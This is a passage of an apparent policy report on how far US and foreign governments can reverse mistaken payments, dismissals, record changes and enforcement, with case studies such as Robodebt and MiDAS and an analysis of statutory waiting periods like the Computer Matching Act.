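At first, people had to get the entries undone one at a time, and by April 18 nearly three dozen had regained their status by going to Social Security offices and proving that they were alive. In early June, about two months after adding the group, the agency changed its records so that they no longer listed the group as dead. From June 23 it added a marker showing that the holder lacked current immigration status, so the records did not return to their original state.

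A few errors may also remain in the Social Security Administration's Death Master File. The Berwyn Group's *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions* reports nearly 6,000 deletions, but also that about 407 of the April entries were still in the file. The analysis is undated, and the agency may have removed those entries since.

Removing a false death record from Social Security's file does not reopen a closed bank account, because the bank has to learn of the correction and decide to act on it. SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit of ordinary mistakes, lists other consequences of a false record, including refused credit, trouble finding work and delayed tax refunds. American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* adds foreclosure. Social Security corrects its own file and gives each wrongly listed person a letter to show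 to lenders, hospitals and other agencies, but the person has to get them to correct their records.

The corrections are sometimes incomplete. The auditors examined 175 people whom Social Security had wrongly recorded as dead between 2020 and 2024. In 78 cases staff had not properly documented why they recorded or removed the death, and in two they had not updated the payment records to restore benefits. Without these reasons, the agency cannot tell whether many errors share a cause.

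Bulk editing could wrongly record far more people as dead. Social Security recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and determined that 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, were wrong. The agency announced in *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (October 2026) that it had added dates of death to 17 million records and updated citizenship information in about 25 million. At the 2025 error rate, about 38,000 of the people newly marked as dead would be alive. The real number could be much lower, since many of the records probably belong to people born so long ago that their deaths are not in doubt. But even a few thousand mistakes would leave that many people with closed accounts and letters to deliver to prove they are alive.

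A person may also be afraid to ask for a correction. In June 2026 Jeremiah Schofield, a former Social Security executive, alleged that Homeland Security had sent the agency a second list, of 2.7 million people, to mark as dead. Schofield said a DOGE member had acknowledged that the aim was to make immigrants leave or have them detained when they came to Social Security offices for help. FedScoop's *SSA hasn’t marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports that Schofield knew of no one on that list whom the agency had marked as dead by October 2025, and that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, said the plan had not gone ahead. The allegation still points to a weakness in any correction process that requires people to appear in person, because those with the most to fear from the government may never use it.

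### Enforcement

Some enforcement mostly changes records, which the government can change back. A tax lien, for example, is a claim on someone's property that makes it harder to sell or borrow against. If the Internal Revenue Service decides that it filed notice of a lien by mistake, section 6326 of title 26 of the U.S. Code requires it to issue a release, within 14 days where practicable, and to state that the filing was an error. A state can similarly restore a driver's license by changing an entry. Correcting a record doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, though. A driver might miss a shift after two days without a license and lose the job after two months.

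Detention, by contrast, is irreversible in practice from the moment it begins. An officer can release someone within hours of a judge's order, and compensation may help afterwards, but neither can give back a week spent in a cell or undo a missed birth.

It can also be unclear whether a court can reverse a deportation. On March 15, 2025, the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had barred his removal there in 2019. The government admitted the error but argued that US courts could not compel it to retrieve a man in another country's custody. On April 10, the Supreme Court left in place an order requiring the government to "facilitate" his release. He returned on June 6 to face criminal charges. Officials carried out this deportation without an AI agent, but software that selected people for removal could multiply such errors without any increase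 in the courts' power to correct them.

Judges already tend to act fastest when they think the harm will be hardest to undo, which helps explain why the foreign students of 2025 got relief sooner than the humanities grantees. This priority is sensible, but slower losses, such as the gradual breakup of a research team, build up while less urgent cases are pending.

### When stopping causes the lasting harm

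Freezing an automated action until someone has reviewed it can itself cause harm. A freeze works well for a dismissal, because the employee keeps working in the meantime. But if a reviewer halts the software that sends benefit payments, recipients suffer the same harm as if an official had cut them off.

A halt can also cost the government money it will not recover. In the layoffs case, government lawyers argued that keeping the employees would cost millions of dollars a week. The government would have received some work for those wages. Its lawyers asked the unions to post a matching bond, which would have protected the government if a higher court later found the injunction mistaken. Illston set the bond at $10. IBTimes UK (2025) also reported an argument that agencies would have to start the layoffs again after a successful appeal, and that it would be "awfully hard to unscramble that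 egg". Illston gave the government five days to consider an appeal before it had to reinstate anyone.

A simple comparison shows when waiting is worth it. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, A the lasting harm from carrying out a wrong action, and B the lasting harm from delaying a correct one. If a review during the wait would catch the error, waiting does less lasting harm on average when:

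p × A > (1 − p) × B

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to stop a $900 monthly benefit now or review the case for a month first. If the recipient is ineligible, waiting costs the government $900 that it will never recover. If the recipient is eligible, stopping the benefit causes an eviction and $9,000 of lasting harm. Waiting is therefore better if more than one in 11 decisions to stop the benefit is wrong. Wrongful detention does so much lasting harm that a much smaller chance of error would justify waiting. But if a suspicious transfer is going to an account that someone could empty within the hour, waiting might lose nearly the whole sum, so holding the payment immediately might be safer.

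The table compares the four classes, with separate rows where actions of the same class differ in how far anyone can undo them.

| Action | Reversal method | Window | Who bears the loss | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment: money sent by mistake | Bank reversal, reclamation after a death, or debt collection | Five banking days for a reversal; 120 days after learning of a death to begin reclamation; longer for a debt | Mainly the government; also recipients who must repay money they have spent | Money that nobody can collect |
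| Payment: money wrongly withheld | Late payment | As long as the agency may still spend the funds | The recipient | Eviction, medical debt, missed treatment |
| Personnel: dismissal | Withdrawal of the notice; later, reinstatement and back pay | Easy until the employee leaves; much harder within months | Employees, and the public that relied on their work | Gaps in health insurance, scattered teams, abandoned research |
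| Data: record changed or deleted | Correction, or restoration from a backup | As long as the earlier data survive | The person in the record | Decisions that others made using the false record |
| Data: record disclosed or copied | Requests or orders to delete copies | Closes in practice once copies spread | The person in the record | Permanent loss of control over the information |
| Enforcement: lien or license suspension | Release or reinstatement | Days or weeks once the agency admits the error | The owner or driver | Failed sales, lost jobs |
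| Enforcement: detention or deportation | Release or return | None for time already lost; return may depend on another country | The person and their family | Lost liberty, separation, lasting injury |

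## Reinstatement, back pay and restitution after wrongful action

In the comparison above, waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong action does lasting harm. If the government could repair its mistakes fully and quickly, that harm would fall close to zero and hardly any delay would be justified. US law on federal employment largely follows this reasoning by letting an agency dismiss someone first and pay later if it was wrong.

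### How the law repairs a wrongful dismissal

The Back Pay Act of 1948 entitles federal employees to the pay they lost through an unjustified dismissal. Congress extended it to more employees in 1966, including those still on probation. The Act now also requires the government to add interest, restore leave and subtract what the employee earned elsewhere. The Act does not cover losses such as a foreclosed house or a missed medical treatment.

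Most employees bring their claims to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an independent agency that took over their appeals from the Civil Service Commission in 1979. An administrative judge hears the case, the board's three members can review the judge's decision, and employees can then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two, can appeal to the board only on a few grounds, such as dismissal for partisan political reasons.

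The leading case on whether a court should step in earlier is *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). In May 1971 the General Services Administration told Murray, a program analyst four months into the job, that it would dismiss her on May 29. Murray argued that she was entitled to detailed written reasons and a chance to answer them because the agency had relied partly on her conduct in an earlier job. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissal on May 28, then extended the order until the responsible official would testify. The government refused to produce the official because it wanted to test the judge's power, and the order was still in force when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled almost three years later.

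In *Sampson v. Murray*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may block the dismissal of a federal employee only if the harm is irreparable and serious enough to outweigh the disruption to the agency. Lost wages do not usually qualify, because the employee can recover them under the Back Pay Act. Embarrassment in front of coworkers was not enough either. In a footnote, the Court left room for extraordinary cases but ruled out the ordinary hardships of having few savings or struggling to find another job. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that, on this reading, a temporary loss of income could never justify an injunction.

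The majority's reasoning suited Murray's case because one employee was disputing a point of procedure, and a working commission could hear the appeal and order back pay. The reasoning suits a mass dismissal much less well if the reviewer cannot hear the claims.

### The probationary firings of 2025

On February 14, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central human resources agency, told agencies to dismiss certain probationary employees by February 17, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. About 25,000 people lost their jobs, according to Arab News (*Trump administration unlawfully directed mass US worker terminations, judge rules*).

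The first order came on March 5, when the MSPB told the Department of Agriculture to temporarily reinstate about 6,000 employees. On March 13, about four weeks after OPM's instruction, Judge William Alsup in California ordered six agencies to reinstate 17,000 people. The same day, Judge James Bredar in Maryland ordered reinstatement at 18 agencies. Agencies began bringing most of the employees back but put many on paid leave instead of returning them to work.

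These orders lasted less than a month. On April 8 the Supreme Court blocked Alsup's injunction because the nonprofit groups suing lacked standing. An appeals court lifted the Maryland order the next day, finding that the lower court probably lacked jurisdiction. Neither court ruled on whether the firings were lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025). The Commerce Department dismissed hundreds of people a second time within days, while some other agencies kept their employees. It is unclear how many of the 25,000 kept their jobs permanently.

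In September, Alsup issued his final decision in *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), holding that OPM's directive was unlawful. He wrote that he would ordinarily have returned the employees to their posts. He did not, partly because of the lapse of time noted earlier and partly because he thought the Supreme Court's emergency rulings showed that it would overturn such an order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* reports that the agencies had also changed. The employees instead got a letter stating that the agency had not fired them for poor performance, according to Defense One (2025). The government still appealed, and told the appeals court that the workers were "simply out of luck", Law360's *25K Workers 'Out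 Of Luck'* reports.

That left the MSPB, where employees argued that the firings were really a layoff, which would have required notice and a ranking of staff by factors such as length of service. *MSPB update* (2026) reports that, in the case against the Department of Homeland Security, an administrative judge ruled that the board could not hear this claim because the department had not followed the layoff rules. An agency may therefore avoid an appeal by ignoring the rules altogether, even though it can face one for following them badly. The employees have taken the question to the Federal Circuit. Six class actions remain active, according to *Update on litigation over the mass termination of probationary employees* (2026).

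For about six months of 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases, after President Trump dismissed one and another retired. In March 2026, it threw out an administrative judge's decisions reversing the removal of immigration judges who had not received the procedures the law requires. It held that the president's constitutional powers prevent it from hearing such appeals (MSPB's *Case Report March 27 2026* (2026)). *Sampson* assumed that a dismissed employee would have somewhere to seek back pay, and for these groups that is now in doubt.

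### Grants and the split between two courts

People who lose grants face a different obstacle, sovereign immunity, which bars suits against the federal government unless Congress has consented. Congress has consented piecemeal, and the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) describes the two main statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a district court for relief other than money damages, such as an order setting aside an unlawful decision. The Tucker Act lets them claim money for a broken contract, but they must bring claims over $10,000 in the Court of Federal Claims.

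Neither court can decide every issue or grant every remedy a grantee may need. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot order the government to perform its side of the agreement (Columbia Law School's *Court of Federal Claims*, 2025), and it cannot decide whether the agency's reason for a termination was arbitrary. A district court can decide that and can reinstate an agreement, but it cannot award damages (Environmental Law Institute's *Jurisdictional Puzzles Plague Cases About Grants*). Judges choose between the two courts by asking where the claimed right comes from and what relief the grantee wants. If both rest on the grant agreement, the case belongs in the Court of Federal Claims.

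In August 2025 the Supreme Court applied this approach to canceled research grants from the National Institutes of Health and let the agency withhold the money while the case continued. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court stays district court order vacating NIH grant terminations* reports the Court's reasoning that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it paid out money it could not get back. Together with *Sampson*, this favors the government whether it dismisses an employee or cancels a grant, because its action stands while the case is pending. An employee's lost wages are usually repairable because the government can pay them later, but the government's grant payments may be irreparable because the grantee may have spent them.

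In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out an order restoring climate grants to cities and nonprofits, sending the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Climate Grants Were Legally Canceled, Appeals Court Says* (2026)). That court can hear some claims for unpaid grants. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (2026), the Federal Circuit allowed more than 300 restaurants and other businesses to pursue pandemic relief money there. In March the First Circuit held that the administration's broad pause of grant funding in 2025 was arbitrary and capricious (Feldesman, 2026).

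*Thakur*, decided in May, divided University of California researchers into two groups. Those who had lost grants through form letters with no specific explanation lost their interim relief, because their claim was essentially about a contract. Those who had lost grants because of their perceived views on diversity or environmental justice kept it, because they relied on the First Amendment. Researchers were therefore worse off if their agency gave no real reason than if it gave an unconstitutional one. This matters for automated cancellations because an agency that processes grants in bulk will often send everyone the same letter.

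Even grantees who win can wait a long time for money. In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) terminated $20 billion in clean energy grants to eight recipients. According to Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words*, a district judge issued an injunction within five weeks, three appeals judges set it aside in September, and the full District of Columbia Circuit restored it in August 2026. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* that the two sides agreed days later to keep the money frozen during the government's appeal. On December 3, 2026, almost 21 months after the terminations, the Supreme Court had still not decided whether to take the case, according to Johansson (2026), in *EPA climate grants*.

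By early 2026 some of the nonprofits had laid off most of their staff, and one had asked the EPA to close its $940 million award, according to Energy Central's *Billions in Climate Grants, Frozen for a Year, Are Back in Court*. A nonprofit that has lost most of its staff might receive all of its grant money and still be unable to run the program.

### Benefits and the limits of back payment

A person who wins a Social Security appeal receives the benefits the agency should have paid. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people who had lost disability benefits in the mass reviews of the early 1980s and later regained them sued for damages for the harm they suffered in between. The Supreme Court accepted that late payment could not fully make up for months without money for necessities. But Congress had not included such damages in the appeals system, and the Court declined to add them. The same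 ruling would apply to beneficiaries cut off by faulty software today.

### Three automated failures

Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have all had to repair mass errors in programs that relied heavily on software.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Its software spread the income in people's tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while receiving benefits. Someone who worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have hidden income. People had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government recorded a debt and collected it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

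The government had no legal basis for debts based only on averaging. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals, but the government kept using it against everyone else. Justice Beach, who wrote the 2026 judgment, thought the illegality was certainly clear by 2017, about two and a half years before the scheme ended.

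The government began refunding the money in mid-2020 and had repaid most of it by the end of the year. The first settlement of the class action added A$112 million. A public inquiry then released documents about what officials had known, and the claimants sought to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

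Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on their circumstances, or ask for an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric injury at A$50,000. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If all of them qualify, the average payment will be about A$3,500 after the litigation funder takes its share. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims will start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

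Michigan's MiDAS system began looking for unemployment insurance fraud in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period and flag the mismatch as suspicious. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they did not answer in time. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

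Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93 percent were wrong. About 44 percent were wrong when an employee had taken part in the decision, so human involvement helped but was a poor safeguard. By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. People harmed by the system sued in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages under the state constitution, unlike the plaintiffs in *Chilicky*. The state settled for $20 million that October.

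People made more of the decisions in the Dutch scandal. The tax administration wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits from the mid-2000s until 2019, often demanding a whole year's payments back over a small error or missing document. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high. There is no overall error rate comparable to Michigan's, because parents entered the process in different ways and much of the harm came from the harsh repayment rule.

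The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021 and offered each recognized victim at least €30,000. It has since recognized more than 40,000 parents, which puts the minimum cost at €1.2 billion before debt relief, larger individual claims and payments to children. The government was still providing redress in 2025.

| | Robodebt, Australia | MiDAS, Michigan | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
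|---|---|---|---|
| Role of software | Calculated debts from averaged income | Found fraud, often with no human decision | Chose applications for checks |
| Errors | All debts based only on averaging were unlawful | 93 percent of the fully automated findings reviewed | No single rate |
| People affected | About 433,000 | Tens of thousands | More than 40,000 recognized parents |
| From start to main compensation | 11 to 13 years | 9 years to the settlement | More than 15 years for the earliest cases |
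| Money for victims | A$751 million collected, to be refunded; up to A$587 million in compensation | About $21 million refunded; $20 million settlement | At least €30,000 per recognized parent |
| Harm that remains | Deaths, psychiatric illness | Bankruptcies, damaged credit | Lost homes, broken families |

Dutch authorities also took more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care, though researchers dispute how often the benefit debts were the cause. Refunds would not repair such harm, or the harm in a smaller case in Arkansas. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how an algorithm there cut home care for severely disabled people, leaving some for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet.

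Robodebt and MiDAS both treated a person's failure to respond as proof against them. Both gave people a chance to object before the debt became final, which was a kind of waiting period. It failed many of them because they did not see the notice, did not understand it or no longer had old payslips. A delay that leaves the burden of proof on the affected person may give little protection unless someone else can also stop the program.

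### Whether compensation can replace delay

The case for relying on compensation is strong. A waiting period slows every action to catch the wrong ones, whereas the government pays compensation only for its mistakes. A court ruling at the end also has the evidence and doesn't have to predict the outcome, as a judge considering a restraining order must. The prospect of paying gives an agency a reason to be careful. Robodebt belonged to a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and The New Daily puts Robodebt's cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Software can also speed up compensation, because an agency with good records knows whom it charged and can refund them all without waiting for applications. Australia's 2020 refunds show that this can work for hundreds of thousands of people.

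Compensating someone for an eviction or an illness is harder than issuing a refund, because an assessor has to establish what happened and what caused it. Faster software in the original program does not speed this up. In the earlier benefits example, the agency made 2,000 wrong decisions before a court stopped it. Ten assessors who each settle two claims a day would need 100 working days to settle the resulting claims. If the agency had worked ten times as fast and had enough cases, there would be 20,000 claims, and the same assessors would need about four years. The agency could hire more assessors or use AI to help them, but it would have to plan for this before it knew that anything had gone wrong. Australia has set aside up to A$60 million just to administer its latest settlement.

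Compensation also reaches fewer people than the original action did. The 125,000 people who registered as Robodebt claimants are fewer than a third of those the scheme affected. Some of the others may have been content with a refund, but people who are ill, ashamed or tired of dealing with the government are likely to miss a deadline.

The deterrent is weaker than one would expect from the totals, because the officials who approve a program rarely pay the compensation themselves. A different government from the one that ran Robodebt agreed to the 2025 settlement, which taxpayers are funding. An administration that expects to leave office before compensation is due may not be deterred at all.

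There are some losses that nobody can sue for, such as research lost during a long layoff, as happened at the Spokane laboratory, or a program that closed because its staff had left.

Compensation alone may be enough if the loss is a known sum of money, the agency can return it promptly without an application, and the recipient can manage in the meantime. A duplicate fee charged to a large company would meet these conditions, but the loss of a benefit that pays someone's rent would not, even though the agency could calculate the amount owed just as easily.

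## Waiting periods already written into US federal law

For several kinds of decision, Congress requires the government to announce what it will do and then wait. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, law professors Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner (2007) ask why lawmakers regulate the timing of government action as well as its content. One reason is that officials may act in haste, and a delay gives them time to learn more and reconsider. Another is that officials may not serve the people they work for, and a delay gives outsiders time to notice and object. The drawback is that a waiting period delays good decisions as well as bad ones.

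The second reason matters more for automated action. A program that waits 30 days will usually produce the same list of names, but in the meantime someone else can check the list.

### Six clocks

| Decision | What starts the clock | Length | What people can do meanwhile | Who can shorten it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New regulation | Publication | 30 days | Prepare to comply, or sue | The agency, for good cause | A court can postpone the rule or set it aside |
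| Major regulation | Publication or Congress's receipt of a report, whichever is later | 60 days | Ask Congress to reject it, or sue over the rule | The agency, for good cause; the president, in an emergency | Most courts will not hear the complaint |
| Layoff of federal staff | Written notice to the employee and any union | 60 days | Check the ranking, look for work, or sue | The president, to no less than 30 days | Administrative appeal |
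| Removal of one employee | Written notice of the proposed removal | 30 days | Answer the charges | The agency, if it reasonably suspects a crime punishable by prison | The appeals board reverses if the error was harmful |
| Request to cancel funds | The president's message to Congress | 45 days of session | Lobby Congress | The president, by releasing the money | The head of the Government Accountability Office can sue |
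| Benefit cut after a data match | Notice of the findings | The program's own period, or 30 days | Contest the findings | The agency, if public health or safety is at risk | A suit for damages, if the breach was willful |

The 30-day wait for regulations in section 553(d) of title 5 applies to rules that bind people in general, not to decisions about named individuals. Section 553 also exempts rules on agency personnel, grants, benefits and contracts, where agencies have a lot to automate. The Department of Health and Human Services voluntarily followed the section's procedures for such rules from 1971 until 2025, when it dropped the policy. When an agency breaks the 30-day rule, some courts treat the regulation as taking effect 30 days after publication, so the only consequence for the agency is the wait it tried to skip.

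The Congressional Review Act's 60-day wait applies to rules on grants and benefits, but only major ones, such as those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The wait gives Congress time to begin a fast-track vote on a resolution against the rule, though the president can veto the resolution. The Act bars courts from reviewing compliance with its terms, and most courts have read this to mean private parties can't enforce the wait.

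The two employment waiting periods start at different points in a decision. Under section 3502, an agency gives 60 days' notice of a layoff after it has chosen whom to lay off, and must explain how it ranked them. The notice mainly gives employees time to prepare or go to court, as they did during the shutdown layoffs of October 2025. Under section 7513, the 30 days start when the agency proposes to remove someone, so the employee's answer can change the outcome. The employee gets the specific reasons, at least seven days to answer and the right to a lawyer, and the agency must then give its decision in writing. Most probationary employees have neither the 30 days nor the right to answer.

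Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel funds may withhold them for 45 days of continuous session, and must then release them unless Congress has approved the cancellation. The release requirement has no effect if the funds expire first. In late August 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, about a month before much of it expired. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, and indicated that the Act probably prevents private groups from suing to enforce it.

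### The Computer Matching Act

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is the closest precedent for delaying automated action, because Congress wrote it for decisions that begin with a computer-generated list of names. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, traces it to Project Match, in which the federal welfare department compared government payroll records with welfare rolls in 1977 to find employees who were drawing benefits improperly.

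The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbade agencies to share a person's records without consent, but it allowed "routine uses" compatible with the purpose for which they had collected the data. Agencies relied on that exception to run matches. In 1979 guidelines, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to consider possible harm to individuals before running a match, but it loosened the guidelines in 1982. By 1988 a House committee knew of no match that the Act's disclosure limits had prevented.

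The 1988 Act imposes one delay before a matching program starts and another before an agency acts against each person. To start a program, the agencies sign an agreement that describes the records, estimates the savings and sets out how they will verify the results. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, made up of senior officials, must approve it. The agreement cannot take effect until 30 days after Congress receives a copy, and the public must get 30 days' notice of the program. OMB's review takes up to another 30 days, so Ortiz puts the minimum wait at 60 days after the boards' approval. An agreement lasts at most 18 months, and a board can renew it for a year if nothing has changed.

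Subsection (p) of section 552a of the U.S. Code sets the delay for each person. Before an agency may suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a benefit, or take other adverse action, because of a match, it must independently verify the information and send the person its findings with an explanation of how to contest them. It must then wait until the response period in that program's own rules has ended or, if there is none, for 30 days. A program's period can be shorter than 30 days. Food stamp rules, for example, generally require only ten days' notice.

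Verification means investigating the specific facts behind the decision. If the match concerns income, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when they had it. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS got the timing wrong because they averaged people's earnings. An agency that followed subsection (p) would have had to find out when the person received the income before demanding repayment.

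In 1990 Congress weakened the rule slightly. A Data Integrity Board can now waive verification if the match concerns only a person's identity and the benefits another agency has paid them, and the board has a "high degree of confidence" in the data. In 1991 OMB proposed guidance on what should count as high confidence but, according to Ortiz, never published a final version.

A person harmed by a breach can sue for damages of at least $1,000, but must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that these damages do not cover emotional distress. The Act also requires an agency to stop supplying records if it has reason to believe the recipient is ignoring the verification rules. That could stop a bad program early, though it depends on one agency policing another.

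### One million records

Suppose an agency compares the records of one million people receiving a $900 monthly benefit with another agency's wage data. Of these people, 10,000 are ineligible, and the match finds all of them. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990,000, or 19,800 people. The agency now has a list of 29,800 names, and about two in three belong to eligible people, even though the match classified 98 percent of eligible people correctly.

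If the agency stops payments at once, all 19,800 wrongly flagged people lose money they are owed. If it instead sends each person a notice, waits 30 days and treats silence as proof of ineligibility, it still cuts off 5,940 of them, assuming 30 percent don't answer. If staff first verify each case and catch nine in ten errors, only 1,980 eligible people get a notice and 594 lose their benefits.

| Safeguard | Eligible people who get a notice | Eligible people cut off |
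|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19,800 |
| Notice and 30 days | 19,800 | 5,940 |
| Verification, notice and 30 days | 1,980 | 594 |

Verification provides most of the protection beyond a bare notice, because it helps people who never open the letter. At half an hour a case, it would take 90 employees about a month. With the 30-day wait, the 10,000 ineligible people would receive two extra payments each, or $18 million in total. If a wrongful cutoff causes $9,000 of lasting harm, as in the earlier example, stopping payments at once would do about $178 million of harm, compared with roughly $5 million with both safeguards.

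By the earlier comparison, a one-month wait is better if more than one decision in 11 is wrong, which here means more than 1,000 false matches, or a false-match rate above about 0.1 percent. If the match were more accurate than that, waiting a month in every case would do more harm than good, and the agency would do better to verify only the doubtful cases.

AI could make verification much cheaper, but it might also make it less independent. The House committee that handled the 1990 amendment wanted to prevent computers from affecting people's rights "automatically" and "without human involvement", but the statute does not require a human to do the checking. An agency could argue that an AI agent satisfies the Act by looking up each person in a second database. If the data in the second database came from the first, the agent would confirm the same mistake thousands of times.

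### Who and what the Act leaves out

The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. It covers matches used to decide eligibility for federal benefits, to recover benefit payments or to compare federal personnel records. It did not cover the 2025 name check on foreign students, because the students were on temporary visas and because permission to study is not a cash or in-kind benefit.

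Congress has also excluded many matches based on their purpose, including those for tax administration, counterintelligence and some criminal investigations and, since 2016, those by inspectors general looking for fraud. An agency can also compare two of its own databases without following the Act, unless it aims to take adverse action against federal personnel. This exception matters more as agencies combine their data, because an agency that lawfully acquired another's records and kept them in its own system could argue that later comparisons were internal.

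The definition also fits newer software poorly. A matching program is a "computerized comparison" of sets of records, but a language model that reads one person's file and flags it as suspicious may not compare it with any other records. For example, some of the humanities grants that ChatGPT reviewed were payments to individuals, but the model assessed short descriptions and did not match them against other records. Ortiz adds that agencies disagree about whether checking a single record counts, and that the Act does not cover matches with data from private companies.

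Nobody has a reliable count of these programs. Congress ended OMB's regular reports on them in the 1990s, and there is no central database. The Treasury Department's *CMPPA Annual Report 2025* records that the department's board approved two new agreements and 56 renewals and refused none. The lack of refusals might mean staff fix problems before proposals reach the board, or that the board rarely examines proposals closely.

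### Citizenship checks on voters

Voting is not a federal benefit under the Act either, so people can lose their voter registration because of a match that the Act's verification rule doesn't cover. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a system called SAVE, which agencies used to query one person at a time, usually an immigrant with a DHS number. In May 2025, DHS linked it to Social Security records, extended it to citizens born in the United States and let states upload whole lists of voters.

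DHS launched the new version without the public notice that the Privacy Act requires at least 30 days before a new use of records. DHS and Social Security published notices that fall but made the modified system effective immediately. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes internal documents that described the system as "not in compliance" and warned of inaccurate citizenship data. People who become citizens do not have to tell Social Security right away, so its files can still list them as noncitizens.

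In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. By June 2026 states had run tens of millions of voter records through it (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). Texas flagged more than 2,700 people, including Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager. Officials removed him from the rolls for not answering a letter in time (NPR, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, 2026). In Travis County, about a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship (The Washington Times, 2026). Nel received notice and time to respond, but officials had no duty to confirm the match before demanding proof.

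The Department of Homeland Security (2026) argued in court that letting users search for many people at once instead of one at a time "just makes a few people's jobs easier" and has no legal effect. That is true of any single search. But a state that had to enter voters one by one would probably check only those it had reason to doubt, whereas a bulk upload exposes every voter to the risk of an error.

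Sooknanan set the system aside on June 22, 2026, 13 months after its launch, for violating the Privacy Act and other laws. The judge did not decide the claims under the Computer Matching Act. The League of Women Voters (2026) had raised that Act in its amended complaint only to the extent that agencies were using SAVE to decide eligibility for federal benefits.

On September 25 the Supreme Court let the system resume while the case continues (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law that forbids officials to restrict the sharing of citizenship information with DHS "notwithstanding" any other law, and thought it probably overrides limits on disclosure elsewhere in federal law. The government could use that reasoning to argue that it may share immigration data without a matching agreement. Subsection (p) should be safer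 from that argument because it restricts what an agency does to a person after a match, not the sharing of data, but the Court did not address it.

A separate federal rule requires states to finish any systematic program to remove ineligible voters from the rolls at least 90 days before a federal election. Courts have disagreed about whether this covers people removed as noncitizens, and the rule gives voters no protection during the rest of the election cycle.

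### The Do Not Pay waiver

Treasury's Do Not Pay system lets agencies check people and companies against several databases before paying them. A 2019 law allows Treasury to waive the matching agreements for these checks. In August 2025, *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025), set the terms for a four-year waiver covering benefits, grants, medical care, insurance claims and other spending. The Treasury secretary authorized the waiver on September 3 (Federal Register, 2025), and HHS has cited it in a notice of a new match.

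The waiver keeps the delay for each person. An agency must still verify a match, notify the person and let them contest it, and the public still gets 30 days to comment before a program starts. The agency must also sign a simpler data-sharing agreement with Treasury, but Vought's minimum terms for that agreement leave out the savings estimate, the assessment of how accurate the records are and the Government Accountability Office's right to inspect them. The waiver also removes the 18-month limit and the 30-day wait after Congress receives the agreement. An agency could run a match for four years without formally reconsidering whether it works, although Treasury must report to OMB each year on the waiver's results.

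The case for the waiver is that agreements take months to negotiate while improper payments continue, and that checking before payment avoids the difficulty of recovering money later. Keeping verification and notice while dropping some paperwork is a reasonable trade if agencies actually verify, but having fewer outside checks will make it harder to tell whether they do.

### Automated actions with no waiting period

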